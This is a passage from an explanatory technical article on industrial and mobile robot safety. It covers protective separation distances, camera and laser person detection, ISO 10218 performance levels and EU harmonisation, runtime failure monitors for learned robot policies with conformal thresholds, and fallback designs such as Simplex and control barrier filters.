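For the warehouse robot, which travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the formula gives 4.1 metres with the same reaction time and allowances. The electrician was six metres away. If the electrician had been walking towards the robot, the gap would have closed at 3.1 metres per second, and the robot would have had about 0.6 seconds before it had to react.

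The formula's result is only as reliable as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives an example in which a robot needs only 24 centimetres, leaving out the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position. It assumes a top speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. But braking from that speed in that time takes 25 centimetres, which would nearly double the result. The walking speed is also an assumption. If someone ran at 3 metres per second towards the humanoid in the table, it would need about six metres, and people are more likely to run when they are somewhere they shouldn't be.

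#### Needless stops

Caution also costs work. Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives the fastest that it may approach a person at distance *d*. If *a* is its braking rate and *C* now stands for all the allowances together, the limit is

*v*_max = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*d* − *C*)) − *aT*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and 0.25 metres of allowances. With these settings, the robot can move at about 1.4 metres per second when the person is two metres away and 0.6 at one metre, and it stops at just under half a metre. In a 15,000-second simulation with recorded human movements, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps of its task. An arm that could swerve around the person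 finished 994 laps, but it strayed from its path, which in a real plant might lead it to hit fixed equipment or confuse the people nearby.

The rule assumes that the person keeps walking toward the robot until it stops, so the robot also halts for people who are slowing down or turning away. Parma and colleagues propose also using the person's measured acceleration to predict the closest approach, which requires a sensor that can track individual people.

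### Laser scanners and cameras

A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps a beam through a flat plane and times the reflections. It detects anything solid enough to reflect the beam, so it does not have to recognize people, but it also stops the robot for pallets and doors. In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (2021), Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues proposed adding a term for the type of approaching object to the separation distance formula, with sensors such as thermal cameras to tell people from machines. The robot could then let a machine come closer than a person. However, if the system mistakes a person for a machine, it applies the smaller distance to that person.

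The scanner's main weakness is that it cannot detect anything outside its scanning plane, which on a mobile robot usually runs at about shin height. Someone lying on the floor may be below the plane, and someone reaching down from a shelf is above it. Engineers can draw this blind area on a plan of the building and add sensors to cover it.

A camera with a trained neural network can recognise a person from their whole body and track their movement. Whether it misses someone depends on combinations of posture, lighting, clothing and viewing angle that nobody can list in advance. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, tested YOLOv8m-Pose, an off-the-shelf network that finds people and their joints, on public video of pedestrians with simulated stationary robots added to the scenes. The network found 43%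 of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other. Even with the paper's best method for estimating where people were on the ground, a robot that should have stopped whenever someone came within half a metre failed to do so in 57% of the dangerous cases in the first scene and 78% in the second.

Missed detections caused more of these failures than errors in position did. Taiwo and Ekechi also tried a safety margin that grew with the uncertainty about each pedestrian's position. When they counted a robot as stopped if any pedestrian triggered a stop, the share of missed dangers fell from 41% to 15% in the first scene and from 71% to 47% in the second, but the robots stood still unnecessarily for 12% to 14% of the time instead of about 1%. Such a margin helps when the network misjudges a pedestrian's position but not when it misses the pedestrian entirely, because the simulated robot kept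 moving if it detected no one.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often a commercial robot would miss someone, because the cameras pointed down from high up, an angle this network handles badly, and nobody had trained the network for the job. They do show that a robot can fail to detect most of the people in view even when its camera is working perfectly.

#### Combining several images

A robot can combine the many images its camera takes each second. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system that recognises a sign only if its neural network detects the sign in enough of the latest images. The chance that the system misses a sign therefore depends on the chance of a miss in each image and on how many detections it requires.

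Requiring a robot to find a person in at least three of five images reduces misses if its detector is good but increases them if it is poor. If misses are independent and the network misses the person in 10% of images, the robot overlooks the person 0.9% of the time. If the network misses the person in 57% of images, as in Taiwo and Ekechi's better scene, the robot overlooks the person 63% of the time.

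Assuming that misses are independent from one image to the next is optimistic. If the network cannot recognise someone crouching behind a trolley, it will probably fail in all five images, and the chance of missing that person stays close to 10%. Collecting five images at ten a second also takes about half a second, which adds 1.3 metres to the protective distance of either robot in the table. The robot must also keep track of a person after detecting them, which a Cruise robotaxi failed to do with a pedestrian it had just hit.

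A mobile robot can combine a scanner that stops it for anything close with a camera that covers the space farther ahead and outside the scanner's plane. This is safer than the scanner alone only if the camera can trigger additional stops but cannot cancel the scanner's.

### Performance levels

Engineers rate how dependably a safety function works using the performance levels (PL) in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, which run from PL a, the lowest, to PL e. At PL d, the function may fail dangerously at most about once in a million hours, or once in 114 years of continuous use. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone. The rating also depends on how the parts are arranged and how well the system detects its own faults.

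The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required PL d and a "category 3" design, in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition instead gives each safety function its own default level, such as PL d for a protective stop and PL c for an emergency stop, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Designers may choose a different level if they justify it with a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative, but ISO's table of contents lists it as normative. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* adds that category 3 is no longer mandatory if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough. Very weak and slow robots need only PL b. Hartmann and colleagues report that such an arm must weigh no more than 10 kg, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

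The stricter level for the protective stop makes sense in a closed aisle at two in the morning, where the automatic stop may be the only one available. But a performance level does not measure how well a detector recognises people, so a network running on PL d hardware can fail to detect the electrician even when every component works as designed.

In a hypothetical case, a robot meets an unexpected person once in 100 hours, and its detector misses one such person in 1,000. The robot will then fail to detect someone once in 100,000 hours, which is ten times the highest failure rate that PL d allows, even if no hardware fails. Staying within that limit would require a detector that misses at most one person in 10,000. The standard does not calculate performance levels this way, but a buyer who sees "PL d" on a camera system should also ask for its miss rate.

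### The new standard in European law

The 2025 edition is more demanding in other respects too. Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the part on robots themselves now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few, and that every manufacturer has gaps to close. Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and led the group that introduced ISO/TS 15066.

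The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the new edition to the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, with effect from 7 September 2026. A machine that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The decision also lists the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, which sets out how far from a machine to place light curtains and similar safeguards.

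This recognition will end in its present form on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive and the Commission's decision repeals the old list. The regulation needs a new list, and according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), the Commission told a meeting in April that publishing the first one was a priority. The minutes also note that manufacturers must involve an independent assessment body for any product in Part A of the regulation's first annex. Part A includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a person detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

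### AI inside the safety function

Neither the performance levels nor ISO 10218 provides a way to show that a neural network is good enough to protect people. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to provide one. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a machine controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. A neural network that triggers a protective stop based on camera images is an example of the first, and a laser scanner that stops a robot with a learned controller is an example of the second.

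The series was still in preparation in 2026. Its first part will contain requirements. The third part gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of it on 11 April. The published guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and available methods. It does not set fixed requirements, so a manufacturer cannot use it to certify a detector.

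Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the company's next humanoid, the fifth generation of Digit, will detect people with its own sensors and an NVIDIA IGX Thor computer, so that it can work near them without a fence. When it detects someone, the robot would choose whether to avoid them, stop or sit. Agility is building the robot before the TS 22440 series is finished. The company wants the series to call for measuring performance, including how well a system notices its own AI failures, and for checking the models after the robot has gone into service.

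The NVIDIA computer has a separate section for safety functions, with its own power supply, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. If those processors freeze, the separate section can still trigger a stop, but it does not make the AI any better at recognising people.

NVIDIA also offers software that monitors a site through fixed cameras. One component checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those the AI was trained on. If it finds a problem, the robot reverts to its onboard safety functions. This protects against errors caused by dim light or steam on the lens, but not against the AI missing a person in a clear image.

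NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that keeps stopping inside trailers because its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When fixed cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the software switches off the forklift's onboard safety system until a worker enters. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept, and NVIDIA argues that it removes the tension between safety and productivity. But the cameras can now cancel a stop as well as trigger one. If they miss a worker, the software also switches off the sensors that might have detected that person, so the case for the design depends on how often the cameras miss someone.

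Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor Agility's includes a miss rate, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public figure for either system. Measuring one would take a long time, because showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000 would require about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Those encounters would have to include people crouching, lying down and half hidden behind pallets.

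## Detecting anomalies nobody listed in advance

A person detector looks for one kind of thing, which its designers chose in advance. When something they hadn't listed caught under the warehouse robot's chassis as it backed away from the electrician, the robot could still react because its motor current was climbing while its wheels stood still. That combination is abnormal whatever the cause.

A monitor for unlisted anomalies may report any of three conditions:

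- a fault in the robot's body, such as a worn gearbox or a dead sensor;
- an input unlike the data that engineers used to train the controller, such as a bin in a new colour;
- a task that is going wrong, such as a gripper that has closed on air.

The person waiting for the bin cares whether the task fails, but faults and unfamiliar inputs are often easier to measure, so many monitors use them as stand-ins for task failure. Such a monitor may raise a false alarm over a bin in a new colour that is just as easy to carry as an old one. It can also overlook a failure when the gripper misses a bin it has picked up a thousand times, in ordinary light and with every motor healthy.

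*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of learned controllers under familiar and altered conditions. One simulated arm had to push two blocks into boxes of the same colour. It succeeded in 89% of 100 familiar runs and in 57% of 300 runs with blocks of other sizes and boxes in other places. A monitor that recognised the altered conditions perfectly and raised an alarm every time would have interrupted 171 of the 260 successful runs and missed 11 of the 140 failures. In another simulated task, pushing a T-shaped object into place, the controller failed in 60% of the familiar runs, so the same monitor would have missed nearly half of the failures in that task.

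It can also be hard to see that a task is failing. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot may complete every movement of washing a cup and still leave it dirty, so cleanliness needs its own test. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a robot can look competent at each step of a long task while risk builds up. It may misinterpret an instruction at the start but do no harm until it touches something several steps later.

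### Fixed limits

The simplest monitor compares one measurement with a limit an engineer has chosen. Common measurements are the force at the wrist, the current in a motor, and the tracking error, which is the gap between where the controller told a joint or wheel to go and where it went. If the warehouse robot's controller orders the wheels to roll back 10 centimetres and they don't turn, the tracking error grows to 10 centimetres. With a limit of 3 centimetres (an invented figure), the alarm sounds less than a third of the way through the commanded movement.

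Such limits react quickly, need no training data and are easy to test. They also detect faults that nobody foresaw, since a jammed wheel, a broken gear and a cable around the axle all produce a tracking error. But a limit must be higher than any value reached in normal work, including when the robot lifts the heaviest bin, so the monitor misses any anomaly that stays below it.

An anomaly can lower a measurement. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, recorded forces in three industrial jobs. When a robot drove screws into a battery housing, the range of force within a normal run averaged 37 newtons. It averaged only 27 newtons when the screw was missing, 31 when something blocked the hole, 32 when the screwdriver missed the hole and 33 when the hole had no thread. On these averages, an upper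 limit high enough to let normal runs pass would have missed all four failures. In another job, plugging in a cable, a misaligned plug raised the range from 7 newtons to 11. An engineer who sets limits by hand has to know how failures change the force in each task.

### Models of normal behaviour

Grambow and colleagues instead trained a model on recordings of normal work and measured how badly it fitted new recordings. Their method has four steps:

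1. Record the position, speed and force at the robot's tool 500 times a second while the task goes well.
2. Cut the recordings into short, overlapping stretches and train an autoencoder on them. This is a neural network that squeezes each stretch into a few numbers (15 in this case) and then rebuilds the stretch from those numbers.
3. Run the network on further normal recordings and note the largest rebuilding error for each signal. These errors become the limits.
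4. While the robot works, rebuild each new stretch, and stop the robot if the error in any signal exceeds its limit.

For signal *i* over a stretch of *T* measurements, the error is

*L*ᵢ = (1/*T*) Σ |*x*ₜ(*i*) − *x*′ₜ(*i*)|

where *x* is the measured value and *x*′ the rebuilt one. A network that has practised only on normal movements tends to rebuild abnormal ones badly, so the error can rise even for a failure that nobody has ever recorded.

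The table gives the results as AUROC scores, where the score is the chance that the model rates a stretch from a failure as more abnormal than a stretch from normal work. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Job | Normal and failed runs | Score for each type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging a cable into a stove (Franka arm, learned controller) | 20 and 50 | Shove by a person 1.00; no plug 0.99; misaligned plug 0.98; wrong connector 0.98; stove out of place 0.78 |
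| Screwing a battery housing (Universal Robots arm, fixed positions) | 140 and 40 | Screwdriver beside the hole 0.97; blocked hole 0.96; no thread 0.84; no screw 0.52 |
| Polishing castings (Universal Robots arm, force control) | 30 and 50 | Shove by a person 0.93; simulated defect 0.71; part out of place 0.37; rough surface 0.27; wrong sandpaper 0.14 |

The paper's abstract highlights scores above 0.96 for cabling and screwing but leaves out the displaced stove, the missing thread and the missing screw. In polishing, three scores fall well below 0.5, so the model usually rebuilt the faulty work more accurately than the good work. Grambow and colleagues attribute this to the large swings in force during normal polishing. The length of the stretches also affected the scores. For the displaced stove, one-second stretches gave the score of 0.78, while stretches of a fifth of a second or less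 averaged below 0.4.

Detection was fast where it worked. The average delay was zero for some failures and between 2 and 182 milliseconds for the others. The zeros are partly due to an operator marking the start of each failure by hand, not always consistently. These delays also depend on a threshold tuned to each type of failure, which requires recordings of that failure. Grambow and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the live system, but they report that variations in the robot's starting position set off false alarms.

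### Monitors for learned policies

A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Vision-language-action models are policies that also take an instruction in words, such as "press the button". Many policies output a short series of planned movements, and the robot carries out the first few before taking a new image. A monitor can therefore examine the network's inputs, internal activity and planned movements, as well as forces and positions.

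Römer and colleagues add two more networks to score how unfamiliar an input is. The first has random, fixed weights, so it always produces the same arbitrary output for a given input. The second is trained to predict that output on inputs from successful runs. Its predictions are close for familiar inputs but poor for inputs unlike any in those runs, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the novelty score.

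They also measure the spread of the policy's proposals. The monitor asks the policy for many proposals at the same moment and divides the space around the gripper into cells. If a share *p*_c of the proposals would put the gripper in cell *c*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*_c log₂ *p*_c

Suppose that 8 of 16 proposals pass an obstacle on the left and 8 on the right, with each group in a single cell. The policy has two clear options, so the entropy is only 1 bit, even though the two groups are far apart. If all 16 proposals land in different cells, the entropy is 4 bits, which suggests that the policy has no clear option. A simple measure of distance between proposals could give the harmless choice between left and right a higher anomaly score than the second case.

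The FIPER monitor sounds an alarm only if the novelty score and the entropy, each summed over the latest steps, are both too high, so one odd image is not enough to trigger it.

A policy can also fail while its successive action proposals stay consistent. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected failed runs of three vision-language-action models and found three recurring patterns: π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, OpenVLA tended to freeze, and π0-FAST made large swinging movements without making progress. Successive proposals became less consistent during the swinging but stayed very similar during the repeated grasps, so a monitor that checked only for inconsistency could miss a robot that kept closing its gripper on air.

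#### Reading the policy's internal features

The detector in *SAFE* (2025) takes numbers from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into movements. A small extra network turns them into a failure score in less than a millisecond. It is trained on failed and successful runs from several tasks, on the idea that failure may look similar inside the policy whatever the task. In a plot from one simulated benchmark, the internal features of failing runs from different tasks gathered in the same region, a "failure zone". The same kind of plot for a real arm with more varied tasks showed no clear separation.

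If engineers label only whole runs when training such a detector, every moment of a failed run counts as failure, including the first seconds when the robot was doing well. For 15% of the runs on the training tasks, Ma and colleagues marked by hand the moment when things went wrong. On new tasks with π0, their best detector separated failed runs from successful ones with a score of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the better of the two SAFE detectors. With OpenVLA, no detector in their main comparison scored above 0.59 on new tasks, although a variant of their method trained first on whole-run labels reached 0.64.

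The scene may also look normal when a movement is about to cause a failure. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to rate the risk in the current camera image and another to predict how the image's internal representation will change once the robot carries out the proposed movements. The alarm sounds if either the present or the predicted risk is too high. This method needs recordings of failures as well, which nobody can collect for a failure that has never happened.

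#### Asking whether the task is on course

A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about images. To use one as a monitor, a program sends it recent camera images, a description of the task and a prompt to judge whether the robot is still doing the task correctly. The model can apply general knowledge that the other monitors lack. If the robot smoothly picks up the wrong cup, the forces are normal and the policy's confidence may be high, but the vision-language model can compare the images with the instruction.

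A monitor that relies on a large language model may detect a failure too late to help. Ma and colleagues write that such monitors can generally recognise a failure only once its consequences are visible, and that querying a large model at every step takes a lot of computation. Römer and colleagues also call the approach inherently slow. Some newer systems have the model predict a failure before the robot moves, but they still require heavy computation, which is one reason to pair a slow language model with a fast detector.

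### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Most of these methods produce a score at each moment, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using successful runs alone. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Choose the share *δ* of successful runs in which a false alarm is tolerable, say 10%.
2. Collect *M* successful runs, say 50, and note the highest score in each.
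3. Put these peaks in order and set the threshold at peak number *k* = ⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th-lowest peak.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the first 50, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or about 9.8%. This bound holds for any score, even a poor one, and for any distribution of scores.

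Scores often rise and fall predictably during a task, so a constant threshold can be too loose at one stage and too tight at another. Many monitors therefore use a threshold that changes over time. At time *t* it is *μ*ₜ + *h*ₜ, where *μ*ₜ is the average score of successful runs at that point and *h*ₜ is a margin. Calibration sets the margin so that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

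The guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover failure detection, so a monitor that never sounds an alarm satisfies it. Kim and colleagues sort safety claims into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical evidence. Conformal calibration provides statistical support for only one claim, the limit on false alarms during successful runs.

That support also depends on having enough runs. With only ten, even a threshold set at the highest peak allows false alarms in up to one in 11 successful runs. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration runs for each real-robot task but averaged their results over target rates from 10% down to 1%, of which ten runs can support only the 10% target. They also used the same runs to train the novelty score and to calibrate it because this worked well in practice, although their proof requires separate runs.

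### When conditions change

The ranking argument no longer holds if the next run takes place under different conditions. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested this on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They trained monitors only on successful examples and calibrated them in the usual scene. Then they changed the folding task by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it, and the spill task by giving the robot a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. In some of these tests, the monitors raised false alarms in nearly every successful run.

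Recalibrating on successful runs from the changed scene helped, but a robot's owner would have to collect such runs after every change. Some of the alarms may have been reasonable, since Xu and colleagues observed that successful runs in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky. But in simulation, thresholds from the usual conditions still worked well after the camera moved by 10 centimetres in the middle of a run.

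A new task is also a change of conditions. *SAFE* calibrated detectors on known tasks and tested them on new ones, where false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare the detector for such changes. They add runs with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. On a real arm, this raised their measure of how well the detector separates failures from successes from 0.55 to 0.67 with π0-FAST, and from 0.26 to 0.38 with π0. (They calculate this measure differently from the AUROC scores above, so the numbers are not comparable.)

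With π0, even the improved detector had an F1 score of only 0.54, while a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. The remedy also requires engineers to think of the changes in advance, so they still have to do some of the listing that these monitors were supposed to avoid.

### Detection, false alarms and delay

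Römer and colleagues report all three quantities for FIPER, averaged over five tasks. Two are the simulated tasks already described. In the other three, a simulated arm stacked blocks, a real arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape, and a real mobile robot pushed a chair into place. For each simulated task, they calibrated on 50 successful runs and tested on 300 to 800. Each real task had 20 test runs, all under altered conditions.

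| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Share of allowed time gone at a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | Looser, without a guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| either score is high | Constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The monitor therefore detects 91% of failures but also raises an alarm in more than a third of successful runs. With the conformal band, it detects fewer failures, and later. Its false alarm rate is then 16%, well above the target rates, which averaged 5.5%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because many test runs took place under altered conditions that the proof doesn't cover.

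The results also varied by task. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs completed without a false alarm, so guessing scores 50%. FIPER reached 66% to 73% in the simulated tasks. On real robots it reached 85% with the rope and 96% with the chair, but each of those figures comes from only 20 runs. For comparison, Xu and colleagues report about 74% on their towel and spill tasks, but they use the best of several monitors in each test, which overstates how well any single monitor did.

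Elapsed time can make a monitor look better than it is. Failed runs often last longer because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. In one simulated benchmark, every failed run lasts until the time limit, so a monitor that only measured elapsed time could separate failures from successes perfectly without predicting failure. The *SAFE* experiments avoid this by comparing runs of the same task after the same elapsed time. They also include 13 tasks on a real Franka arm, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. On the real-arm tasks left out of training, no method scored above 0.64, whereas the best SAFE detector averaged 0.78 on new tasks in simulation.

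Detection performance depends on the policy as well as the monitor. Liu and colleagues compared monitors with two policies on the same ten simulated tasks. OpenVLA completed 54% of its runs and π0 completed 80%. In the alarm times below, a missed failure counts as an alarm at the end of the run.

| What the monitor uses | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: average alarm time | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: average alarm time |
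|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs (Xu and colleagues' preferred score) | 53% | 81% of the run | 86% | 45% |
| Novelty and spread of proposals (FIPER) | 81% | 81% | 87% | 52% |
| Internal features (the simpler SAFE detector) | 69% | 64% | 87% | 38% |
| Present and predicted risk (Liu and colleagues' own) | 77% | 33% | 87% | 40% |

With π0, the four methods are almost equally accurate. With OpenVLA, FIPER is the most accurate, but its alarms come so late that the robot has little time to react. Predicting the risk is four percentage points less accurate than FIPER, but the average alarm comes earlier by almost half the run. The monitor of unfamiliar inputs works well with π0 but does little better than guessing with OpenVLA, so a good result with one policy is weak evidence that a method will work with another.

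### Why most alarms may be false

Researchers often test monitors on sets of runs in which a third or more fail. A robot in regular service should fail far less often, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose, for illustration, that a warehouse robot carries out 10,000 tasks and 50 of them really fail. A monitor that detects 95% of failures and falsely alarms on 1% of normal runs produces

- 0.95 × 50 ≈ 48 true alarms;
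- 0.01 × 9,950 ≈ 100 false alarms.

Two alarms in three are false, even though few of the learned monitors above come close to this accuracy. If *π* is the share of tasks that fail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

With FIPER's 91% detection rate and 35% false-alarm rate, the same 10,000 tasks would produce about 46 true alarms and 3,480 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 75 would be real. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a warehouse where conditions rarely change, because many of FIPER's test runs took place under altered conditions.

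If the detector catches 95% of failures, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.48% for half of the alarms to be true. Conformal calibration can guarantee a rate that low only with at least 209 successful runs, all from the conditions in which the robot will work. With a stricter threshold, the detector would also miss more failures.

Another option is to check each alarm a second time. If the second check dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones (also invented rates), about 45 true and 10 false alarms remain. This works only if the two checks tend to make different mistakes, and two monitors that use the same blurred camera image will often make the same one. Even without a second check, a monitor whose alarms are mostly false can be useful if the robot responds with a short pause, but it is much less useful if every alarm shuts the robot down.

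## Switching to the rest state in time

An alarm helps only if it sounds while the robot can still drop its task, start its fallback and reach a rest state before it harms anyone. The last safe moment to switch is the latest time at which the robot can do this.

For a robot that stops by braking, the last safe moment depends on the robot's own share of the protective distance, which is how far it travels before and during braking. At speed *v*, with a delay of *τ* seconds after the alarm and a braking rate *a*, this is

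*D* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*

Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, twice as hard as the warehouse robot in the earlier examples. If the brakes act after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it travels 0.45 metres during the delay and 0.56 metres while braking, so it stops in about one metre. Waiting two more seconds for a slow monitor adds three metres, which brings the stopping distance to about four metres.

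If the electrician stood six metres ahead, this robot would have about 3.3 seconds before the last safe moment, so it could wait for the slow monitor. If the electrician were walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the last safe moment would come after 1.1 seconds, and the slow monitor's result would arrive almost a second too late.

The robot can make up for a slow monitor by driving slowly. To stop within one metre despite the extra two seconds, it would have to travel at about 0.4 metres per second. But it would have to drive that slowly on every trip, including the great majority on which nothing goes wrong. It is usually better to use a fast, simple mechanism to determine when to switch.

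### The Simplex architecture

The controller that does a job best may be one that nobody can verify, such as a large neural network. The Simplex architecture lets such a controller run a machine without anyone having to trust it. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The architecture has three parts:

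- an advanced controller, which performs well but may contain errors;
- a fallback controller, which is simple enough to verify;
- a decision module, also verified, which chooses which of the two is in control.

The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

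The decision module has to identify the states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the fallback, starting from there, keeps the machine in recoverable states, which therefore form an invariant set under the fallback controller. A robot half a metre from a wall and heading for it at 1.5 metres per second is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything. But it needs 0.56 metres to stop, so its state is not recoverable.

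If the fallback only brakes, and its delay is negligible, a state is recoverable when the distance to the wall is at least *v*²/2*a*. Suppose the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot is 0.6 metres from the wall, and the advanced controller wants to continue at 1.5 metres per second. The robot could still stop now, but by the next check it would be 0.45 metres away and too close to stop. The decision module must therefore switch to the fallback now.

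The same reasoning applies at every check. Either the advanced controller's command keeps the robot in a recoverable state, or the fallback takes over while the robot is still in one. This holds however badly the advanced controller performs.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes three ways to decide when to switch:

- Shrink the recoverable region by the most that the state could change before the next check, and switch whenever the robot is outside the smaller region. This is quick but tends to switch early.
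- Simulate the robot until the next check and see whether it stays in the region. This works only if the model predicts a single outcome.
- Compute every state the robot could reach by the next check, and switch if any of them is outside the region. This allows for uncertainty but takes more computation.

Some designs hand control to a backup that nobody has verified. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested such a design on a simulated arm, with a larger policy taking over when a small policy's internal activity signalled a coming failure. On its own, the small policy failed in 646 of 700 runs. Switching in response to these warnings rescued 10.1% of the failed runs, compared with 4.6% when the larger policy took over equally often but regardless of the warnings. The larger policy may help finish the task, but nothing guarantees that it will bring the arm safely to rest.

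### Plans that end in a stop

Engineers usually work out the recoverable region in advance, but in a warehouse it changes whenever someone moves a pallet. Fail-safe motion planning checks for a way to stop in the scene as it is now. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets out the procedure for vehicles:

1. Propose a plan with two parts: the movement intended until the next planning step, and a fail-safe manoeuvre from there to a safe state.
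2. Compute every place that other road users could occupy while the plan runs.
3. Accept the plan if it never crosses any of those places.
4. If it does, adjust the intended movement and check again. If no new plan passes, carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous plan.

The vehicle starts in a safe state with a verified stopping manoeuvre available, and it accepts a new plan only if that plan also contains one. It therefore always has a verified way to stop.

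Suppose the robot in the braking example makes a new plan every half second. At 1.5 metres per second, it needs 0.75 metres for the intended movement and 0.56 metres to stop, so it must verify that about 1.3 metres of floor ahead is clear. If a stack of pallets hides everything more than 0.8 metres ahead, and the planner counts hidden floor as occupied, the robot must slow to about 1 metre per second, whether or not anyone is behind the pallets.

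*Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) uses the same rule of falling back on the manoeuvre from the previous plan. "Not-at-fault" is a weaker guarantee than "no collisions", since another vehicle can still hit a robot that has stopped in time.

The planner can be learned. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) does not assume that a planner's proposals are safe or even physically possible. It aims to train and then verify a separate controller that follows those proposals where it is safe to do so.

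### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the advanced controller's command completely. A safety filter changes it as little as safety requires. If the controller asks for the command *u*_des, the filter sends the motors the command *u* that makes

|*u* − *u*_des|² as small as possible, subject to *h*′ ≥ −*γh*

Here *h* is a number that is positive when the robot is inside its safe limits and zero at the edge, and *h*′ is its rate of change. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function. The condition allows *h* to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so the robot can approach the edge without crossing it.

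If the robot must stay half a metre from a wall, *h* can be the distance *d* minus 0.5. Driving towards the wall at speed *u* reduces *h* at the same rate, so the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5)

With *γ* set to 1 per second, the filter leaves a request for 1.5 metres per second unchanged when the robot is three metres from the wall. At 1.5 metres it cuts the speed to 1 metre per second, and at half a metre it stops the robot.

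A larger *γ* lets the robot work at full speed for longer, but the brakes may not be able to stop it in time. With *γ* set to 3, the filter first intervenes when the robot is half a metre from the edge of its permitted area, but the robot needs 0.56 metres to stop. The robot then cannot carry out any command that would satisfy the condition.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe this problem and two others in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. For some robots, the calculation may not finish before the next command is due. Near the edge, small fluctuations can also switch the constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the robot judder and wears out its motors. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for robots with little computing power because it can do most of the calculation in advance.

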